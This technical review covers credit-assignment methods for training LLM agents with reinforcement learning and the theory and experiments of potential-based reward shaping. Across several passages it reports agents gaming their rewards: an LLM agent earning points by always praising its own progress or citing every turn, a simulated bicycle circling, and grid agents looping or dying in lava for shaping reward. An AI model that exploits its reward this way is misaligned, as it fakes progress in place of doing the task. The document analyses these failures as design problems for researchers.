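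The division departs from the theory because the true ratio compares an action's probability with and without knowledge of the outcome, whereas HCAPO compares it with the probabilities of other actions in the same attempt. Suppose the model would open an unlocked door with probability 0.95 whether or not it knew the outcome. The true ratio is 1. If the average for the attempt is 0.8, HCAPO gives the action 1.19, so the action gets extra credit just because the model was likely to take it. HCAPO also cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones in failed attempts, because their final reward is zero.

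Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid estimating the hindsight distribution altogether. If each action leads to one definite next state $s'$, and the chance of success depends only on the current state, Bayes' rule reduces the ratio to

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)}$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability of eventual success. The algorithm merges all the attempts at a task into one graph, in which identical states share a node. It sets $\Phi$ to 1 at the goal and 0 at failures, then works backwards, giving each state 0.95 times the average of the states that followed it. The factor of 0.95 makes detours cost something. A step's credit is the change in the logarithm of $\Phi$, which makes $\log \Phi$ a potential.

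For example, ignoring the 0.95, suppose half the attempts go from a state with $\Phi = 0.5$ to one with 0.8 and half to one with 0.2. The logarithms of the ratios are +0.47 and −0.92. An attempt that took the better step but failed later still gets credit for that step, because other attempts show that it led to a promising state. GraphHCA then standardises the credits of all steps leaving the same state before adding them to the GRPO advantage. With two equally common options, this always gives +1 and −1, even if their chances of success are 51% and 49%, so the size of the difference is lost, much as it is when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

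*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does not use hindsight. Its method, GACA, starts from two advantages: GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt, and a step-level one from an earlier method, GiGPO, which finds steps where the agent saw exactly the same observation and compares how the attempts went from there. The step-level comparison is more specific but noisier, because few attempts may share an observation. GACA mixes the two separately at each step:

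$$A_t = (1-w_t)\,A_t^{\text{attempt}} + w_t\,A_t^{\text{step}}, \qquad w_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1)$$

The quantity $c_t$ measures how improbable the agent's response was, relative to the average response in that attempt. A typical response has $c_t = 1$ and a step-level weight of 0.75. The reasoning is that an improbable response tends to mark a point where the agent could have acted in several ways, so its choice is more likely to matter. In a check on 64 points, two fresh responses led to different actions 18% of the time at the higher-scoring points and 10% at the lower-scoring ones. This supports the link between improbable responses and varied actions, but varied actions need not lead to different outcomes.

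*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, October 2026) has the agent identify the important steps itself. The searches are so long that the agent must periodically replace its history with a summary, and each summary must cite the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. An agent could exploit this by citing everything, so the algorithm checks the citations against other attempts at the same question, matching searches that retrieved similar documents. In a successful attempt, a cited turn normally gets extra credit. It gets more if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cited a matching turn, but no extra credit if failed attempts cited one too. In a failed attempt, a turn can receive a larger penalty if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cited it. The algorithm applies these credits and penalties by multiplying each turn's GRPO advantage by a weight.

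### How large the gains are

The first three methods share two tests. ALFWorld is a text-based house where the agent does chores, such as heating an object and putting it away, in at most 50 steps. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that matches a description. The models are small versions of Qwen2.5. Self-Credit's main test is BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions require many searches through a fixed collection of documents. The table gives success rates or accuracy for each method and for the closest competing method reported in its paper.

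| Method | Test and model size | GRPO | New method | Closest competitor | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6% | 91.4% | GiGPO, 90.8% | 8.3% of training time |
| GraphHCA | ALFWorld, 7 billion | 73.4% | 96.9% | GraphGPO, 94.1% | 0.06% of training time |
| GACA | ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6% | 98.2% | HGPO, 96.0% | About 0.02% (measured on the 1.5-billion model) |
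| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus, 32 billion | 33.3% | 47.0% | ECHO, 41.4% | Writing the cited summaries |

HCAPO takes longer because the model processes every attempt a second time. Zhu and colleagues put the extra time at about 10 seconds per training iteration, compared with 0.14 seconds for building their graph and calculating the credits. GACA instead reuses probabilities already computed during training.

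The reported gains over GRPO depend heavily on which GRPO result serves as the baseline. Tan and colleagues took theirs from earlier papers. On WebShop, with the 7-billion-parameter model, they report 66.1% for GRPO and 73.8% for HCAPO. Zhu and colleagues report 75.4% for GRPO on the same test, which is higher than HCAPO's score. The GACA paper also copies its baselines, and compares them with the best checkpoint of a single trained model for each size. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reports 96.9% on ALFWorld, against a copied 72.8% for GRPO. But in GACA's own training setup, using only the credit for the whole attempt reached 85.9%, so more than half of the apparent 24-point gain comes from something other than the new way of assigning credit.

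Differences between the step-level methods are smaller still. HCAPO leads GiGPO by 0.6 points on ALFWorld, which is well within the variation between HCAPO's training runs, and GraphHCA leads GraphGPO by 0.4 points or less on WebShop. GraphGPO scores a step by the shortest known path to the goal, which amounts to assuming the agent will do everything right afterwards. When Zhu and colleagues scored steps by the best outcome instead of the average one, leaving the rest of their own method unchanged, success on ALFWorld fell from 95.7% to 90.1%.

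Controlled comparisons like these are better evidence than the headline gains. GACA's success rate was 96.9% when the weights varied by step and 93.1% with the best fixed mixture. Shuffling the same weights among the steps of each attempt reduced it to 88.5%, so it matters which steps get which weights.

ALFWorld and WebShop also suit these methods unusually well because attempts often pass through identical states, which GiGPO and GraphHCA need for their comparisons. The best scores on ALFWorld also leave little room to improve. Zhu and colleagues got a similar result on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that the model sees as images, with 84.0% against GRPO's 71.1%, but Sokoban is also a small world with exact, repeatable states.

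Results from open-ended search are less encouraging for methods that match states. In Yin and colleagues' tests on GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, GiGPO scored 13.3%, compared with 34.3% for GRPO and 23.4% for the model before this training. Self-Credit scored 39.2%. On BrowseComp-Plus, part of Self-Credit's advantage over GRPO comes from its summaries, which allow much longer searches (39 turns on average, compared with 13). SUPO is a fairer comparison because it also summarises, but it gives every turn equal credit. It scored 36.9%, ten points below Self-Credit. The test has only 83 questions, though, so Self-Credit's 5.6-point lead over ECHO, a method that credits the turns an agent chooses to keep in memory, amounts to fewer than five questions.

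Penalties mattered more than positive credit in Self-Credit. Removing the extra penalty for turns cited only in failed attempts lowered accuracy from 47.0% to 34.9%, and the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model learned to keep searching without committing to an answer.

### When no attempt succeeds

All these methods divide up a reward that the agent has already obtained. If every attempt scores zero, RUDDER's network learns to predict zero everywhere, so there are no changes in its predictions to redistribute as reward. Hindsight credit has no successes to work back from. In GraphHCA every state has the same $\Phi$, and in Self-Credit the weights multiply an advantage of zero. Better credit assignment therefore helps only with groups of attempts that contain a success.

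Adding new rewards can provide a signal from failed attempts. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a short assessment of its progress before each action. A positive assessment adds 0.1 to the reward and a negative one subtracts 0.1, so two failed attempts can receive different scores. With Qwen3-4B, success on ALFWorld rose from 86.7% with GRPO to 96.9%. However, about half of the gain came from letting the assessments guide the agent's actions, before they counted as rewards.

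The added reward can also change the task. An agent can earn 5 points over 50 steps by always approving of its own progress, but only 1 point for completing the chore. Wang and colleagues therefore phase out the assessment reward late in training, so the agent finishes by learning from the original reward alone.

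## Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Rewarding progress can help an agent that rarely reaches its goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a particular place. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) recount in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that an agent rewarded for moving towards the goal learned to ride in small circles, collecting reward without arriving. They also mention a football-playing robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

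Suppose the bicycle starts 100 metres from its goal and earns a point for every metre it gets closer, but loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 100 points. If the bicycle instead rides in a circle 10 metres across, each lap takes it about 10 metres closer and then back, earning about 10 points. Ignoring discounting and any reward for arriving, after 11 laps it has earned more than it would by riding straight to the goal, and it can keep earning points indefinitely.

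If the bicycle also lost a point for every metre it moved away from the goal, a lap would earn nothing. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this idea into a general method called potential-based reward shaping.

### The shaping theorem

The designer gives each state $s$ a potential, $\Phi(s)$, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives a shaping reward on top of the base reward:

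$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng and colleagues proved that this addition leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. The proof adds up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

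Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. If the last potential is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The same happens in an infinite episode with $\gamma < 1$ and bounded potentials, because $\gamma^N$ goes to zero. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

The same argument works from any later state. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the action that was best before is still best.

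For example, suppose a corridor has squares A, B and C, followed by the goal, with potentials of −3, −2, −1 and 0 respectively. The discount factor is 0.9, and the base reward for reaching the goal is 10.

| Move | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 |
| B to C | 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 |
| C to the goal | 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1.0 |
| B back to A | 0.9 × (−3) + 2 = −0.7 |

An agent that walks straight to the goal collects discounted shaping rewards of 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3.0. One that goes from A to B, back to A and then on to the goal collects 1.2 − 0.63 + 0.97 + 0.80 + 0.66, which is also 3.0. The discounted reward for arriving is 8.1 for the first agent and 6.6 for the second, so the direct route is better by the same margin with or without shaping. With shaping, the agent also gets a signal at every step, even on attempts that never reach the goal.

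### Whether any other kind of bonus is safe

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that this form is necessary, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. Any bonus that is not a difference of potentials changes the best policy in some task, so the designer needs further assumptions about the task to rule this out.

A bonus that isn't potential-based can still leave the best policy unchanged in some tasks. If the best action in each state is worth at least 0.5 more than any alternative, a bonus that can never add up to more than 0.1 cannot change the choice. The designer has to know the size of that gap, whereas the potential-based form is safe without this knowledge.

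In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a method on this gap. The method uses the critic's estimates to check whether a bonus would make a worse action look better than the best one, and lowers or raises the bonus only if it would. They tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very sparse rewards, using a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations. The new method outperformed the unmodified bonus, which none of the earlier methods that preserve the best policy did. Its guarantee that the best policy stays the same assumes correct values, but during training the critic's values are only estimates.

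### Potentials as first guesses

Shaping can help even though it leaves the best policy alone, because it changes where learning starts. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved this for Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values and corrects an entry after each step. One learner receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to all its estimates for state $s$. Given the same experience, the two make identical corrections, because the error for the shaped learner is

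$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

and moving the potentials inside the estimates gives the error for the other learner:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \big[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big]$$

The learners also choose actions with the same probabilities if the choice depends only on the differences between the estimates in a state. Most common rules meet this condition, including always taking the action with the highest estimate.

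A potential is therefore an initial estimate of each state's value, and a bad estimate can slow learning. Wiewiora points out that when initial estimates are below the true values, the time to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic tasks, optimistic estimates keep the growth polynomial.

A similar identity holds for methods with a critic. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) shows that the TD error with shaping and a critic estimate of $V(s) - \Phi(s)$ equals the TD error without shaping and an estimate of $V(s)$. Shaping therefore stops affecting the policy updates once the critic has fully adjusted to the potential, so any benefit has to come before then.

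### Discounting and the end of the episode

The guarantee requires the $\gamma$ in the shaping reward to match the learner's discount factor. Suppose a designer leaves it out and uses $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ while the agent discounts at 0.9. The square before the goal has a potential of 3, the goal has 0, and the base reward for arriving is 1. Entering the goal gives 1 − 3 = −2, whereas waiting gives 0 forever, so the agent waits. With the correct formula, entering still gives −2, but waiting forever gives −0.3 per step, for a discounted total of −3, so entering is better.

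Episodic tasks need more care because the agent can influence where an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second, but shaping makes the first worth $1000\gamma$ and the second worth $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the first whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1.

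The leftover term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ causes the problem. Grześ solves it by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Setting the last shaping reward to zero, which Grześ had suggested in earlier work, does not solve the problem, because the potentials of the states just before the endings can differ in the same way.

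Giving every ending the same non-zero potential leaves the best policy unchanged if $\gamma = 1$ or if all episodes have the same length. Otherwise, the leftover term depends on when the episode ends. With a final potential of 10 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the term is 9.0 after 10 steps and 3.7 after 100, so a car could gain by crashing early. The condition matters for HPRS too, since the driving episodes can end in a finish, a crash or a timeout.

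Grześ's rule also sets the potential to zero when an episode times out. Some learners, however, treat a timeout as an interruption and add the critic's estimate of the return that would have followed. Using the usual potential is consistent with that calculation, because the critic's estimate already has the potential subtracted.

All of this assumes that the potential stays fixed during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews methods whose shaping rewards change as the agent learns. It finds that common parts of modern systems, such as stored experience and automatic rescaling of rewards, add further conditions for leaving the best policy unchanged.

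### Keeping a non-zero final potential

Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode can hide how close a failed attempt came to the goal. Suppose the only base reward is for reaching the goal, and two attempts from $s_0$ both fail, one close to the goal and one far away. Both get a total shaping reward of $-\Phi(s_0)$, so their returns are equal.

The effect is even stronger with GRPO when it compares the total scores of whole attempts. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so shaping adds the same number to every score, and subtracting the group average removes it. Potential differences can help a GRPO-style method only if it uses them to credit individual steps, as GraphHCA does.

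Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, keep the usual potential at the end of an episode. Their method first solves a simplified version of the task, such as a map that records only which rooms connect. Each room's value in that solution becomes the potential of every position inside the room. An episode that ends in a room near the goal then has a higher return than one that ends far away.

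This breaks the guarantee, so Cipollone and colleagues train two learners on the same experience. The first chooses the actions and receives the shaping rewards, so its best policy may differ from the best one for the original task. The second receives only the base reward and learns from what the first one does. It still converges to the best policy for the original task if the first learner keeps trying every action with some probability and the algorithm is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions that another policy chose. PPO and GRPO are not off-policy in this sense.

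In a simulated building with eight rooms, the agent learned noticeably faster when the final potentials were non-zero than when they were set to zero. Errors in the simplified map slowed learning but did not prevent it. The agent still found the way when Cipollone and colleagues added first one and then two passages to the map that the building did not have.

The guarantee is weaker because it covers only the second learner, and only in the limit of unlimited experience. The first learner decides how the agent behaves during training. Cipollone and colleagues also derive a bound on how much worse the first learner's best policy can be, but it is very loose. With eight regions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and combined errors of 0.01 in the simplified map, the bound allows a loss of up to 1,600 in tasks where no policy can earn more than 1.

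### Shifting the whole potential up or down

Adding the same constant to every non-final potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can decide whether an agent learns at all. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this by looking at the first update. At the start all estimates have the same value, $Q_0$. The update raises the estimate for an action only if

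$$r + F > (1-\gamma)\,Q_0$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $Q_0 = 1$, the combined reward has to exceed 0.05 to raise an action's estimate. A step towards the goal with a combined reward of only 0.03 lowers the estimate, and the agent tries other actions next time. If $Q_0$ is too low, even a poor action may raise its estimate, and the agent keeps repeating it.

They demonstrated this on a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each state under the best policy as the potential. This is the best guidance a potential can give, because the best actions then earn zero and all others earn less. An agent that started with estimates of 0 learned quickly, but agents that started with estimates of 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps.

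Changing the initial estimates of a neural network is awkward, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding $b/(\gamma-1)$ to every non-final potential adds $b$ to every reward except the last. Their formula for the shift is

$$b = (1-\gamma)\,Q_0 - r_{\text{step}}$$

where $r_{\text{step}}$ is the ordinary base reward per step. In a version of the grid that gave a reward only at the goal, and with a potential based on distance, agents found the best route within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched their initial estimates.

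The last step is the exception because the final potential must stay at zero. In another version of the grid, every step had a base reward of −1. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and initial estimates of 0, the formula gives $b = 1$, which lowers the potentials by 20. The agent then gets an extra 20 for any ending, including running out of time. In some training runs with the correct shift, the agent learned very quickly, while in others it kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out.

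The method also helped with DQN, which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, with a penalty of 1 per step. Of the shifts Müller and Kudenko tried, only 0 and 1 let DQN solve the task reliably. A shift of 1, which cancels the penalty per step, gave the best policies.

No constant shift gives every shaping reward the right sign. Suppose a car's potential is the fraction of the lap it has completed, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the car completes the lap at a steady speed in 300 steps. Each step raises the potential by 0.0033, but discounting takes away about 1% of the potential already reached. After the first third of the lap, the car therefore gets a negative shaping reward at every step, even though it is driving well. These rewards still cancel over the whole episode, as the theorem requires, but a learner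 that looks only a few steps ahead may draw the wrong conclusion.

### An experiment with walls and lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much such effects matter in practice by training PPO agents on two small navigation tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. The grid is 9 by 9 squares, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Between them is a barrier with a single opening, and its position changes each episode. The barrier is a wall in one task and lava in the other. An agent that steps into the lava dies and gets a base reward of zero. Reaching the goal earns between 0.1 and 1, with more for arriving sooner, and an episode times out after 324 steps.

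The agent has no memory and sees only the 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 area around it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar changed only the rewards between conditions and registered their main comparisons before the runs. They trained each condition with 10 different random seeds, for a total of 160 runs of 3 million steps each.

They compared the base reward alone with two potentials. One was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, which ignores walls and lava. The other was minus the length of the shortest open path. Both were scaled to −1 at the start and set to zero at the goal and in lava. Another condition, like the bonus in the bicycle example, rewarded any reduction in the straight-line distance without penalizing moves away from the goal.

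The results on the lava task follow. Average success is the success rate averaged over all of training, so it is higher for agents that learn sooner. Early deaths are the share of episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava.

| View | Added reward | Average success | Runs that never learned | Early deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | None | 56% | 1 of 10 | 22.5% |
| 7 × 7 | Straight-line potential | 45% | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
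| 7 × 7 | Shortest-path potential | 84% | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |
| 7 × 7 | Bonus without a penalty for retreat | 0% | 10 of 10 | 7.7% |
| 5 × 5 | None | 44% | 2 of 10 | 18.7% |
| 5 × 5 | Straight-line potential | 45% | 1 of 10 | 58.2% |
| 5 × 5 | Shortest-path potential | 79% | 0 of 10 | 43.0% |

The shortest-path potential helped because the agents' main difficulty was finding the opening. Without shaping, the agent was still on the near side of the barrier in 88% of the timeouts on the lava task with the larger view. The shortest path leads through the opening, while the straight line often leads into the lava. The advantage over the base reward was only just statistically significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) but clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). Computing the shortest path requires a complete map of the grid, so this potential gives the agent a good part of the solution during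 training.

The bonus without a penalty for retreat failed in all 20 runs, 10 on each task. The agents moved in loops in almost every episode. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares can earn about 2.0 in discounted reward, which is comparable to the return for reaching the goal. The straight-line potential uses the same distances but subtracts the reward when the agent retreats, and most agents trained with it did learn.

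### Why dying can earn a shaping reward

The early deaths happen because the potential must be zero at every terminal state. An agent halfway to the goal has a straight-line potential of −0.5. If it steps into lava, its potential rises to 0 and it receives a shaping reward of +0.5, whereas the best possible step towards the goal earns only about +0.12.

This does not change which policy is best over a whole episode. The discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, and only the goal earns a base reward, so a policy that heads for the lava is never the best. But PPO estimates advantages largely from the next few dozen steps and from a critic that is still inaccurate, so an agent that has hardly ever reached the goal is likely to favor +0.5 over +0.12.

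The shortest-path potential gives a similar reward for dying, but it raised early deaths much less with the larger view. The direction of the guidance probably matters too, since the straight-line potential leads agents up to the lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had not registered the death rates as a main comparison, so they treat these figures as exploratory.

Lowering the potential next to the lava to keep agents away didn't help. With such a term added to the straight-line potential, 56.3% of early episodes ended in lava, and average success hardly changed. This is because, under the formula, the agent loses about 0.12 when it moves next to the lava but gets it back if it steps in, since the final potential is still zero. The opening is in the same row as the lava, so the term also penalises the approach to the only way through.

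Raising all the non-final potentials by 1 would turn the reward for dying into a penalty, but it would also penalise reaching the goal. With the shortest-path potential, the penalty on the last step would be about 0.92, almost cancelling the base reward for reaching the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried this shift only on the task with the wall, so its effect on deaths is unknown.

### When shaping makes an easy task harder

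On the task with the wall, agents learned well without shaping, averaging 89% success with the larger view and 94% with the smaller one. This left little room for potentials to help, and with the smaller view they lowered average success. The straight-line potential reduced it to 82%, a statistically significant drop. The shortest-path potential reduced it to 65%, because in three of its ten runs the agents never learned and went round in loops until time ran out.

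One possible cause of the failures is the small reward that a negative potential gives for standing still. At the start, where the potential is −1, the agent gets 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 for each step it stays still. Without discounting, this adds up to as much as 3.2 over a full episode. In the three failed runs, the agent collected more undiscounted reward in episodes that timed out (about 2.6) than in episodes that reached the goal (about 2.1).

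Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by raising the potential by 1, which penalizes standing still instead of rewarding it. Two of ten runs still never learned, so the reward for standing still cannot be the whole cause. They suggest that an agent with a narrow view may be unable to learn the adjusted values, because the potential depends on its position in the whole grid, most of which it cannot see. They did not test that idea, and how often such failures occur elsewhere is uncertain because the experiments used only ten runs per condition on two small grids.

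## Dividing a task into ordered stages

The shortest-path potential helped agents get past the lava, but computing it required a complete map. Designers often know the order in which the parts of a task have to happen, which is simpler information than a map. For example, an agent in a locked building has to find the key, go through the door and then reach the exit.

Suppose a task consists of 30 binary choices, and only one combination is correct. An agent that guesses at random and gets a reward only for the complete solution needs about a billion attempts on average ($2^{30}$). If it also gets a reward for each correct block of ten choices, and keeps each block once found, it needs roughly three thousand ($3 \times 2^{10}$).

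This gain depends on three conditions. First, all the blocks have to be short. Blocks of 20, 5 and 5 choices still take over a million attempts, nearly all of them spent on the longest block. Second, the agent has to repeat what it has found reliably. If it repeats each finished block correctly 90% of the time, the total rises only to about 3,400 attempts, but at 10% it rises to about 114,000. Third, the choices that earn a block's reward have to be part of a complete solution. If most ways of earning the first reward make the second block impossible, the agent may keep one of those.

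### Reward machines

Rewarding stages requires keeping track of which ones the agent has completed. The right move at a given spot depends on whether the agent already has the key, and a fixed bonus for touching the key would encourage the agent to touch it repeatedly. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) track progress with a small automaton that they first proposed in 2018. Its state, $u$, records how far the task has got. A labelling function turns each step in the environment into a list of events, such as "key" or "door". These events move the automaton from one state to the next, and its state determines which reward applies.

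For the key, door and exit task, the machine needs three states and an end state. In the simplest version, the door is unlocked, but going through it counts only once the agent has the key.

| Machine state | Event that matters | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$: no key yet | Key | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$: has the key | Door | $u_2$ | 0 |
| $u_2$: has gone through the door | Exit | End | 1 |

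All other events give no reward and leave the machine's state unchanged. As with Bozkurt and colleagues' automaton, the agent sees both $u$ and the state of the environment, so any ordinary learning algorithm can use the pair as its state. Machines can also include loops, alternatives and steps that may come in either order, but they cannot count without limit because they have finitely many states.

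The machine helps when the learner can use its rules. It does not make the reward denser by itself, since the agent still gets a single reward of 1 at the exit.

### Learning from one step in every stage

If the agent wanders through the door without the key, an ordinary learner finds out only that the door is no use in $u_0$. But the rules also show that the same step would have moved the machine from $u_1$ to $u_2$. After each real step, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) adds one such artificial experience for every machine state. The agent may therefore have learned the way to the door by the time it first picks up the key.

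This works only if the environment responds the same way in every machine state. A real lock would violate this if only the machine kept track of the key, because the door would open in $u_1$ but not in $u_0$. The environment's state would then have to include the key, and bumping into a locked door would no longer show what an agent with the key could do. CRM also needs an off-policy learner, so it can't be used with PPO or GRPO. With Q-learning, it converges to the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

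Toro Icarte and colleagues tested CRM on a simulated robot with six joints that had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. With CRM, the robot averaged 9 laps by the end of training. The same learning algorithm without CRM was still no better than a random policy after 30 million steps. CRM was unreliable on another task, in which the robot had to pass a series of points and got its reward at the last one. The robot couldn't reach the last point without passing the others, so CRM's artificial experiences contained no extra rewards.

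### Shaping from values on the machine

The machine can also supply a potential. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small task in which the agent can choose any event, and calculate the value $v(u)$ of each state $u$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values in the example are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. They then use $-v(u)$ as the potential. The table compares the resulting rewards with those from using $v(u)$ instead.

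| Step | Reward with $\Phi = -v$ | Reward with $\Phi = v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in $u_0$ | 0.081 | −0.081 |
| Picking up the key | 0 | 0 |
| Staying in $u_1$ | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Going through the door | 0 | 0 |
| Staying in $u_2$ | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Reaching the exit, including the base reward | 2 | 0 |

By the shaping theorem, both versions leave the best policy unchanged. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that the negative version encourages progress because staying in a later state earns more. However, the step that picks up the key earns less than standing still, so the agent is encouraged to progress only once it has learned the value of the later states. Neither version guides the agent toward the key, because the potential is constant within a stage.

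The negative version also has the problem that led agents into the lava. In an office task, for example, an agent that breaks a decoration ends the episode but earns a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1.0. In the experiments, shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in small grid worlds but made every method worse in a continuous-state task where the agent had to touch moving balls in various orders.

### When the quickest way to finish a stage spoils the next

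Toro Icarte and colleagues also tried hierarchical control, with a separate option for each transition of the machine and a higher-level policy to choose among them. Each option gets a bonus for completing its own transition, so the agent can learn long before it finishes the task. This worked best on the series of points, where the robot reached the last one in under 90 steps.

But each option learns to finish as soon as possible, regardless of what comes next. In the office, the agent fetched coffee from the nearest machine even when another was better placed for the delivery. The running robot reached each turning point at full speed and overshot, so it completed about 6 laps. With CRM, it learned to slow down before each turn because its value estimates covered the whole task.

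*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) studies this trade-off theoretically for subgoals that an agent can visit only once per episode. Rewarding these subgoals greatly reduces the computation needed to reach the goal, but if there are several routes, the agent may not find the shortest one.

A bad first stage can make the second stage impossible, not just longer. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with nine connected rooms. The agent has to visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room and then go to the top-right one, but no path leads there directly from the bottom-right. An agent that picks the easier first stage may end up in the wrong room.

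### From a specification to a graph of subtasks

The DiRL method builds on SpectRL, an earlier language designed for staged tasks and introduced in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020). A designer specifies goals to achieve and conditions to maintain throughout, and can combine them in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a designer can write "achieve key, then door, then exit, while avoiding lava". A compiler turns the specification into a task monitor, which resembles a reward machine but also stores how well each requirement has been met, measured by the margins of temporal-logic robustness.

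SpectRL gives partial credit to unfinished attempts. If an attempt ends at stage $d$ of $D$, its score is

$$R = \alpha + 2C\,(d - D) + C_{\text{min}}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how close the agent came to the next stage, $C$ is the largest size $\alpha$ can have, and $C_{\text{min}}$ is a lower bound on the score of a finished attempt. Suppose the task has three stages, $C = 1$ and $C_{\text{min}} = 0$. An attempt that never finds the key scores between −7 and −5, one that stops after the key between −5 and −3, and one that stops after the door between −3 and −1. Coming close to the next stage therefore never earns more than reaching it.

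This preserves the ranking of individual attempts but can change the ranking of policies. Suppose a policy finishes half the time, scoring 0.5, and otherwise never finds the key, scoring −6, for an average of −2.75. A policy that always gets through the door but never reaches the exit might average −2, so it ranks higher even though it never completes the task. Jothimurugan and colleagues therefore guarantee that the best policy stays the same only in deterministic environments, though they found that the method also worked in random ones.

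SpectRL was tested on a simulated robot that had 40 steps to visit up to five places in order while avoiding an obstacle. It came close to 100% success in every run with three places and in four of five runs with four or five places. Agents trained directly on robustness did poorly on these tasks. They saw only the robot's current state, which does not show which places it has already visited. Removing the partial credit from SpectRL also hurt performance, especially on the longer sequences, so its memory of visited places was not the only reason for its success.

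DiRL turns the specification into a graph whose nodes are regions to reach and whose edges are subtasks. It trains a separate policy for each edge and estimates the probability $P$ that the policy succeeds. Each edge has weight $-\log P$, so adding weights along a route corresponds to multiplying probabilities. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard graph search method, then finds the route with the lowest total weight.

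Suppose the agent in the nine rooms reaches the bottom-right room 95% of the time but gets from there to the top-right room only 10% of the time. It reaches the top-left room 80% of the time and gets from there to the top-right room 90% of the time.

| Route | First stage | Second stage | Whole task | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the bottom-right room | 95% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.35 |
| Through the top-left room | 80% | 90% | 72% | 0.33 |

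DiRL chooses the top-left room. It also trains each policy from the states where the previous one ends, because a policy trained from other starting points might fail there. On a 16-room map, DiRL learned all five of a series of increasingly long specifications, while no competing method learned any beyond the second. The number of training steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges, much as expected for a staged search.

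This efficiency depends on a simulator that can restart training from any state the agent has already seen. Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest that a physical robot would have to repeat the earlier stages each time. Any failures in those stages would reduce the efficiency further.

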